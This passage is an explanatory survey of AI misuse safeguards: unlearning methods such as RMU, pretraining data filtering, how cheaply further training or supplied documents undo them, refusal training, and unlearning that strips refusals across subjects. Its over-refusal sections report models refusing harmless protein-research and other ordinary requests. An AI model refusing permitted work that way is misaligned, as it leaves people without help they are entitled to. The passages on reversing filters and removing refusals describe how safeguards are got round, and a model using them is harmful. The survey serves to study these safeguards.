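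Unlearning may not be responsible for the whole drop. The baseline was the original model's answer to the retained question alone, but that model may also answer differently when given two questions. In one example from Hu and colleagues, it explains Euler's theorem differently when the query also includes a laboratory problem. The benchmark gives no score for the original model on paired questions, so it can't show how much of the drop would have occurred without unlearning. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is far from perfect.

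Inserting forget-set terms into harmless questions is a cleaner test. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each of a set of multiple-choice MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", skipping questions where that might be correct. The original model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy on the altered questions fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. A version of RMU with extra training against attempts to recover the knowledge did worse than guessing in every category tested.

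BLUR draws on a list of forget-set terms rather than a single term. One example is an abstract algebra question with the possible answers 0, 4, 6 and Mpro, a viral enzyme. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, but SCRUB's rose from 59.6% to 60.2%, and that of negative preference optimization fell only from 57.5% to 56.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these two methods make the forget-set terms less probable, which would make them easier to reject as answers.

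Dang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. With "SARS-CoV-2" as the inserted term, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two similar methods, and by 43.3% for six methods based on preference optimization. For negative preference optimization, it fell by 27.8% or 50.9%, depending on how the method protected other knowledge. The choice of terms may explain part of the disagreement, since a very frequent forget-set term might be a stronger trigger than one drawn at random from a long list. The two groups also trained their models separately, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

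It is therefore too early to say which family of methods is more robust. RMU's weakness is much better established. It appears in all three experiments, and its size was about 19% of the original accuracy in both of the last two.

Dang and colleagues also tried adding small random disturbances to the retain-set activations during training to make the model less sensitive to trigger words. This restored an average of 66.3% of the lost accuracy for the three misdirection methods, but only 34.2% for RMU itself. They note that this repair does not erase any knowledge either. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the disturbance itself, which is applied without regard to what different parts of an activation represent. If harmful and harmless knowledge overlap there, the disturbance affects both.

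All of these tests measure harm to legitimate users, not the opposite error, in which a model helps with something dangerous because nothing in the request resembles the forget set.

### Can harmless knowledge add up to a dangerous capability?

Even a method that removed a topic perfectly might leave the capability in place. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge is usually something fairly localized, such as a fact or a pattern, while a capability combines many pieces, often from different fields. A model that has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis might find another route using the ordinary chemistry it still knows. In cybersecurity, a model might use basic programming concepts to work out how to exploit a flaw.

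They describe the influence of a few known training examples as relatively easy to remove, and general knowledge that many documents contain as harder. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still, because a description of a software flaw can help both an attacker and the person fixing it. Abilities like solving problems by combining language with reasoning are the hardest to remove, because no identifiable set of examples produced them. For this reason, they see privacy, where the target is a specific record, as the most promising use of unlearning.

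*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the training data. A developer can delete a single paper about designing viruses before training, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can learn from many documents.

These are arguments, not experiments, and they hold only if the remaining knowledge is enough to fill the gap and the model reasons well enough to fill it. The second condition becomes easier to meet as models improve. The first depends on the task, and better reasoning can't always make up for missing information, for example when the only way to obtain it is a long series of laboratory experiments.

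Li and colleagues' approach suggests a reply. They divide knowledge into a large body of general science, a narrower band of specialized knowledge close to weapons work, and the weapons knowledge itself. They hoped that removing the specialized knowledge would also remove most of the weapons knowledge, while leaving general science almost untouched. A cyberweapon has several components, so removing knowledge of some of them should reduce the danger, and they tried to choose components used mainly for offense.

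The reply is logical because losing any one piece that has no substitute can disable a capability that needs many pieces, as in the example of six facts and three steps. The assembly argument shows that a developer can't judge safety by counting harmless pieces, but it leaves open whether every capability can be rebuilt once an essential piece is gone.

It is harder to say whether such pieces exist in practice and whether a method can isolate them. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and used them to check whether unlearning extended to more dangerous knowledge. They report that models with lower scores on the public questions are less capable of malicious use. But answering a withheld question is not the same as completing a task.

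A result from Thaker and colleagues suggests that the dangerous part of biology can be separated from the rest, even though RMU lost nearly all introductory virology. They trained a simple classifier to separate WMDP questions from MMLU questions, so that a filter could block the hazardous ones. On questions held back from training, the filter reduced the hazardous biology score from 63.7% to 31.7%, about as far as RMU had, but reduced the virology score only from 52.4% to 49.4%.

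This is weak support, because the two question sets may differ in style as well as in how hazardous they are. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in a standard heading, which appeared above many of the harmless questions and none of the hazardous ones. Without the heading, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Experiments with models that never trained on the topic are a better test of separability, since they avoid the injected noise.

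The case for separability is also stronger in some fields than in others. In biology, a small body of specialized knowledge could plausibly be essential for a weapon but of little use to most people. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognize and avoid them in new situations. For chemistry, Li and colleagues wrote test questions but did not attempt unlearning, because they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability.

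### What counts as unlearning

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether removing a dangerous capability is unlearning at all. Yoon and colleagues, who reserve the word for deleting specified data, say it isn't. If A(D − S) is again the model retrained on the data D without the forget set S, their condition is

Dist(unlearned model, A(D − S)) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of difference and τ is the largest difference allowed. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between the ranges of models that the two procedures could produce. Researchers may choose different measures, but the model to match is always the retrained one.

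By this standard, RMU is not an unlearning method. Yoon and colleagues classify it as obfuscation because it makes a model unreliable on certain inputs without making it match a retrained model, and they say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. Triantafillou and colleagues, by contrast, call the deletion of specified data "untraining" and list the removal of dangerous knowledge among their examples of real unlearning, citing Li and colleagues' work.

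This doubt predates the 2026 papers. In a comment under the 2024 note on RMU, a WMDP researcher wrote that they were no longer sure whether to call the method unlearning or a robust form of refusal. The researcher also explained that their paper had mostly assumed that outsiders could train the model further through a company's interface, and that the company could apply unlearning afterward.

The two definitions can require opposite results. A model retrained without a hundred papers on a dangerous technique would still know the technique if other documents covered it, as with the circles in the data set of shapes. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should then know it too. That is reasonable for a company that has to honor a deletion request, but a complete failure for one that wants to prevent weapons from being built.

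Retraining is also an odd standard for RMU because Li and colleagues assembled their own forget sets and applied the method to models that other people had trained. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that in such cases the forget set may not be part of the training data. If it isn't, D − S is the same as D, and the model to match is the original one, with all its hazardous knowledge.

In response to objections, Yoon and colleagues say that stopping a model from answering is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see, but not when the knowledge must also stay gone after the model is modified. They accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" as a reasonable compromise if researchers say exactly what each one guarantees. If retraining is too expensive, they want researchers to name the best available substitute or make a more modest claim.

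Safety requires suppressing the capability whatever its source, because a weapon is just as dangerous if the knowledge behind it came from documents outside the forget set. Yoon and colleagues are right that this is a different goal from deleting data, and that success at one is not evidence of success at the other. Their definition has the practical advantage of specifying a model to compare with, though few can afford to train it. A developer who wants to suppress a capability has no such model and must first decide what users should be unable to do with the unlearned model's help.

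## Filtering training data by token, document and topic

Unlearning is applied to a model already trained on a subject, whereas filtering keeps text about the subject out of training. But the developer still has to choose whether to filter by token, document or topic, and the text that mentions a dangerous subject may not be what makes a model good at it.

### Whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages. For the first, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 papers in the hazardous biology forget set that Li and colleagues had assembled for WMDP, which gave them a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The rest went to a small classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents, which rejected those whose predicted probability of being about the target subject was above a threshold.

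O'Brien and colleagues give a simplified illustration of the two stages. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it passes immediately. Advice to cover your cough so that you don't spread pathogens contains a listed term but then passes the classifier. A text that gives the steps for creating a pathogen fails both checks. The procedure covered more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

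The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more specialized text. For the first 500 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist, which removed the 8.42% of documents that contained two listed terms. In the final phase, their "strong" filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36% of documents, while their "weak" filter also used the classifier and removed 4.96%.

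This crude rule did very little damage. Scores on hazardous biology fell to near chance, while scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed, apart from a slight drop on MMLU with the strong filter. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who now think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. However, they tested the retained biology knowledge with high school and college level questions, so they could have missed a loss that only a specialist would notice.

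A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

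Chen and colleagues also compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. A large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful did best, but running it on all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they tried adding it as a second step after a lighter classifier. The model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. A classifier's score for sorting documents is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from the documents that remain.

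### Single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered training data more finely. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability because the models they could train were too small to show a real one. They aimed to remove medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology.

They labeled a sample of text using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and had other language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, about 600 in all. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, and kept spreading until no more qualified, so it could cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the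 word "catheter".

Labeling all the training text like this would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used the sample to train a much smaller classifier. The filter removes single tokens, but the classifier has to classify each one using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

They tried two ways of withholding the medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads a medical token as context but is not trained to predict it. With *removal*, the token is also replaced by a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words from reading them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

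Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

where C is the computing spent on training the filtered model, and C₀ is the amount that would make a model trained on unfiltered text equally good at predicting medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. In other words, a model trained with token removal was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Both figures grew with model size.

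Prediction improves slowly as computing increases, so a 7,000-fold difference in computing corresponds to a moderate difference in prediction and doesn't mean the filtered model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance, although token filtering lowered them further on one of the two. The methods differed more when the models had to write answers to common health questions. With token filtering, answers were roughly ten times less likely to be correct than the unfiltered model's, and one stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect.

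Filtering by token helps because medical text often appears in documents about something else. For example, one article in Rathi and Radford's data is about a greenhouse that grows vegetables in water, but it includes a sentence on *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole article.

Suppose a collection has ten documents of 1,000 tokens each. Two are pages from a medical textbook with 800 medical tokens each, four are news articles with 50 each, and the other four have none.

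| What the filter removes | Medical tokens removed | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| The two textbook pages | 1,600 of 1,800 (89%) | 400 |
| The textbook pages and the news articles | 1,800 of 1,800 (100%) | 4,200 |
| Medical tokens only | 1,800 of 1,800 (100%) | 0 |

To remove the last 200 medical tokens, document filtering also has to remove another 3,800 harmless ones. The last row assumes a perfect classifier, but the real one disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. Even so, when Rathi and Radford varied the share of text removed from 3% to 50%, token filtering consistently reduced the model's performance in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medicine.

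Even a small increase in classification errors still makes the filter much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found when they flipped some of the labels at random. Their remedy is to remove anything that looks even slightly medical and rely on larger models to learn the harmless subjects from what is left. This worked, but it somewhat reduced performance across the board, so a developer with a poor classifier loses part of the benefit of filtering tokens rather than documents.

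### Text about a subject and text that improves a capability

A classifier like this one finds text related to medical *knowledge*, but the developer wants to remove text that improves medical *capability*. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these are different. A clinic's opening hours are related to medicine but teach a model almost nothing about it. A statistics textbook may help a model interpret a drug trial without ever mentioning a patient, so the classifier could miss influential passages in it.

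Rathi and Radford argue that the two targets overlap well enough in practice, because the filtered models became much worse at medicine, especially at larger scales. If harmless text taught a lot of medicine, larger models should have learned more of it from that text, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have narrowed. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that this gap widened on removed subjects as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and stayed small on other subjects.

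This is good evidence for medicine and similar subjects, where much of the capability is knowledge. It is weaker evidence for capabilities that depend mainly on reasoning, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

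An experiment with protein models suggests that a model can learn something about a filtered topic from the data that remains. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model learns from sentences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some of them without viral proteins and then tested how well they could rank the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their rankings and laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, or about 36% as much. That percentage is uncertain (13% to 60%), and some of the filtered models' improvement may come from similar non-viral proteins that this filter left in.

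The effect also varied widely between virus families. Most of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had reduced the largest model's performance at all. The average for all viruses therefore overstates the protection for most families.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous biology papers so that the content was false, hoping that a model trained on them would become confidently wrong. Instead, further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions. If so, text without the relevant facts can improve the measured capability, and a filter for hazardous facts isn't designed to remove such text.

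### One removed topic, or several

A developer may also want different rules for different parts of a removed subject. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test whether their filtered models could still recognize medical text. The models could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Their explanation is that the models mostly learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, and everything in the removed subject is unfamiliar.

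A model trained with token removal can still learn a single refusal rule covering all of medicine. After some training in refusal, it refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But this would not let a developer train a filtered model to refuse questions about infectious disease while staying helpful about neurology.

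Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, lets a developer decide after training which topics to remove. It adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each dual-use subject, and directs much of what the model learns from virology text, for example, into the virology module. The developer can then delete that module or keep it for approved users. With modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one model has 16 possible configurations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and much better than filtering when only part of the text had labels.

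The unit is still a topic, and someone has to decide where its boundary lies. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

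### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering has its clearest advantage over unlearning when a developer releases a model's parameters and anyone can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, the kind of text the test questions were based on. The models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. In the same study, the protection from *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, collapsed after a small amount of the same training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

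O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50 in computing, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. The second estimate may be too low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run, but the cost of computing is clearly not the main obstacle to reversing the filter.

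O'Brien and colleagues think the data needed to undo the filtering may be hard to obtain. Producing the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous texts would be harder to assemble than these relatively harmless substitutes. If so, the filter's durability would depend on how scarce the removed material is outside the training data. Where suitable data is available, the protection is cheap to undo. Such data was available for the protein models, and restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins took at most about $80 of computing.

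In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated Rathi and Radford's medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. Across the four sizes, models needed between 1.3 and 2.2 times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering, a far smaller advantage than the compute slowdowns would suggest.

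They also argue that any filter, however fine, can only estimate what a model will learn from the text that remains. Their method therefore briefly applies gradient ascent to some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training. This raised the largest model's resistance to about 20 times that of document filtering alone, or 2.09 million tokens, with little change in its performance on general text.

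One filter stopped working after 100,000 tokens of further training, while another withstood 300 million. The models and subjects were different, but the unit of evaluation probably explains part of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper, and O'Brien and colleagues measured how many questions it answers correctly. A model can learn the wording of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Neither measure shows how much further training someone would need to get practical help with a harmful task.

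### When the model can search

In all of these tests, the model has to answer without being given the relevant information. To test what happens when the information is provided, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question ("closed-book"), but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was also in the prompt ("open-book").

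Filtering removed the facts but not the model's ability to read, so a search tool can supply them again. The unit of threat is then the model together with the tool, but a closed-book test evaluates only the model.

Circuit breaking helped by making the filtered models fail even when they were given a passage containing the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

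O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that someone who can find the information with a search tool could use the tool without the model, so the model would provide little *uplift*. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

This is convincing for the questions in the test, since a non-expert could answer them by reading one abstract. It is much less convincing when the hard part is finding the right papers, understanding them or combining them. The user in Bogen and colleagues' example already had a recipe and needed someone to explain one of the reactions. The open-book test can't show how much a filtered model would help with work like that, because every question came with the one relevant passage and required a single answer. Filtering may still offer some protection here, since a model without the background knowledge could be worse at judging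 which sources to trust or how they fit together.

Rathi and Radford think filtering training data also gives message filters more to detect, because a model that lacks the background has to reason at length about whatever a search turns up. This applies only to models that a developer hosts and monitors. For such models, O'Brien and colleagues even see the open-book result as useful, because a company could keep dual-use documents in a database and let the model search it only for trusted users.

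### Which behaviors filtering can prevent

O'Brien and colleagues also consider why filtering worked for biology when it had given poor results elsewhere. Two other groups had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Those groups suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behavior in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of one group's models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant to further training.

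They propose that the earlier explanation holds for *propensities*, the things a model tends to do, but not for knowledge. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can filter it out by removing those documents. Being insulting, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford make the related point that a model trained on text filtered for toxicity has still seen all the words it would need to be toxic, only in other contexts.

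O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, but it fits the evidence so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. It also makes sense, since a document filter can remove only what is concentrated in certain documents.

Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They expect their results to extend to filtering against misaligned behavior, such as removing stories about AI systems that turn against people, or information about how developers test and monitor their models. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, these two proposals should turn out differently, though neither group tested this. Filtering may well keep a model from gaining knowledge of how a monitoring system works, but the model could still acquire a propensity to deceive from novels, history books or its own later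 training.

Offensive hacking requires both knowledge of particular flaws and general programming skill, so it fits neither category. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it among the cases where it is still unclear how effective filtering can be.

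## Refusal training judges requests, while harm depends on use

A developer who can't remove hacking knowledge without removing ordinary programming skill can leave both in the model and train it to refuse certain requests. The safeguard then depends on whether the model can predict from a request what someone will do with the answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

The training data pair requests with replies that follow a written policy. Yuan and colleagues describe how this worked for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Each safety-related request had a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with its own rules. A model read the request and the rules, reasoned about whether to comply, and wrote a reply. A second model discarded replies that broke the rules. OpenAI then trained on the remaining examples with the rules deleted from the prompt, so that the model would learn to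 recall and apply them. Finally, the model wrote its own replies and received a reward when it correctly refused or complied.

No policy lists every possible request, so a model has to generalize from its training examples. It usually doesn't know who is asking or why, so it judges a request by its wording and subject. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions to o3 about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and refused the one that asks for the same information but begins with "Tell me how to". A licensed fireworks technician or a bomber could have sent either version.

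### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Refusing a safe request is called *over-refusal*. In one example from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a user asked for help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech. Llama 3 8B replied that it could not create such a site.

Current models have largely stopped making this mistake on older tests such as XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the time on XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the time on FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. Developers may have trained models to handle the familiar trick phrasings without improving their underlying judgment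 as much.

Over-refusal is also common in specialist work. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for different proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly regulated pathogens or toxins. They called the last group "dual-use". A separate set of 15 requests had an explicitly harmful purpose. These are the refusal rates for some of the models, in percent:

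| Model | Human protein | Dual-use protein | Explicitly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for human proteins from its refusal rate for dual-use ones. Grok does best, at 78.7 points, and Gemini gets only 13.2. But this score counts refusing the dual-use requests as correct, even though those requests have a legitimate research context. One is for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward an antidote. The benchmark assigns risk by the protein's identity, so it has the same weakness as a model that refuses requests based on their subject. If the score used the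 explicitly harmful requests instead of the dual-use ones, Gemini would nearly match Grok, with 92.2 points to Grok's 97.0.

Some of these refusals come from separate classifiers, not the model's own training. Weidener and colleagues suspect this is true of Anthropic's models. In the September 2026 test of six models, an input classifier accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that nearly all questions about diagnosing rare diseases were blocked before the model had written anything.

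Agents, which use tools as well as answer questions, make the same kind of error. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with a given action or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the others. More reasoning did not always help, as Gemini 3.5 Flash over-refused in 16.1% of cases with minimal reasoning and 33.9% with high reasoning. However, the benchmark contains about twice as many scenarios aimed at over-refusal as at the opposite error, and the two sets may not be equally difficult.

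Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 open models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content for toxic ones. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%.

Developers may still face a trade-off. Models from different developers differ in both how well they recognize harm and how cautious they are, and a model that recognizes harm poorly will both refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. Comparing models from the same developer is more informative. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more. Greater caution can also bring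 no benefit. In the protein test, Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5, which already refused all the dual-use and explicitly harmful ones.

### Harmful uses that look harmless

The opposite error is to answer a request that looks safe but comes from someone with a harmful aim. Suppose a user asks for an email telling a colleague that a project is due tonight and the details are in the attachment. The email is routine if the attachment is a schedule but phishing if it is malware, and the model drafts it without access to the attachment.

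In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a use is harmful depends on its context, which someone with a harmful aim can keep from the model. The model then lacks the information to decide correctly, however well its developer has trained it. Their first example is phishing, where the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails at all.

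Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. A developer might repair the defect that a jailbreak exploits, but a model that writes the email has followed its rules. They find the same problem in disinformation, since someone could ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterward. They therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, close to where the harm would occur. For example, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses to defend against phishing.

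The argument is very strong for phishing, because a harmful email and a harmless one can be identical. It is weaker for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and conclude that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping one. But a safeguard can be worthwhile without preventing every misuse. If making a weapon has a necessary step that hardly anyone else asks about, a model could block the task by refusing questions about that step and still help with the rest of bioengineering.

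They also wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were other steps, such as culturing cells. That was in early 2024, and models have since become much more useful for such work. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic finds it difficult to say whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons, and takes precautions as if it could. Greater capability makes the problem more serious but doesn't refute the argument, because a more capable model may have no more information about who is asking.

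### When the content itself is the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor allow two exceptions, child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. The first is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse correctly without knowing the user's purpose. In that case, the unit of intervention and the unit of threat are the same.

They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the subject consented. They still consider it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because that gives up far less than blocking all emails. So a safeguard inside the model can make sense even when the model lacks the context, as long as refusing every such request gives up little enough. Their essay's title is too strong for that position. *AI safety is sometimes a model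 property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Sometimes the user also supplies the missing context. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, but this only works when users reveal their plans.

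Harms that are independent of context are hard to identify. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that is meant to cover only harms with no legitimate use, and leaves out areas such as data privacy where context matters a lot. Yet the index covers offensive cyber operations, some of which are ordinary work for penetration testers.

### Removing refusals in one subject

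The right reply depends on the setting, so a company may want to remove some of a model's refusals. A medical chatbot, for instance, has to give medical advice. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) tested whether unlearning can remove refusals in one subject without affecting other subjects.

They used two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For cybersecurity, they collected 620 prompts that Mistral refused and 700 that Qwen refused, and used negative preference optimization to make those refusals less likely. The forget set contained only refusals, so the models never trained on harmful answers. In a second experiment, they did the same with 637 prompts from a category they called "safety". They stopped training before general knowledge scores fell by 3% or more, then measured refusal rates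 in seven subjects. These are five of them, in percent:

| Model and refusals removed | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen, none | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 10.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 32.0 |
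| Qwen, safety | 13.0 | 18.3 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 25.0 |

When safety refusals were the target, cybersecurity refusals fell by about as many points as safety refusals did in both models. This reverses the usual mismatch, in which deleting one fact may do too little. Here, a change aimed at one subject also altered the model's behavior in several others. The forget set defined a subject, but the method acted on refusal, which occurs in all of them.

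The cybersecurity experiment had a much narrower effect, especially on Qwen. "Safety" may have been a broad target, since its prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests and GPT-3.5 classified which of them belonged in the category.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread *emergent misalignment*, a term from earlier research in which models trained on insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The term seems too strong for these results, which measure how often a model refuses. A model that has stopped refusing is less safe, but not necessarily malicious.

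To limit the spread, they added a retain set of refusals from the other subjects, along with harmless prompts so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The retain set was one to three times the size of the forget set. They conclude that this largely restored the lost refusals, though not always completely. With unlearning, recovery was uneven. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered fully, from 10.0% to 69.5%, but its refusals of biased requests rose only from 39.5% to 56.5%, compared with the original 96.5%. Qwen regained about half of its lost cybersecurity refusals and about a fifth of its lost bias refusals. Mistral recovered better when they trained it on compliant answers instead of unlearning its refusals.

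The test is also biased toward the remedy, because the retain set covered the same subjects the test measured. A developer can't add retain examples from a subject that nobody thought to check.

### Why some refusals fell together

Mushtaq and colleagues then looked for a way to predict the spread from the original model. They took 200 prompts on each subject and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, in layer 5, where earlier research suggests that a model is working out whether to refuse. After subtracting the average, they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This gave them a vector c for each subject. They compared it with the activation h for a prompt on another subject, using cosine similarity:

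similarity = (c · h) / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

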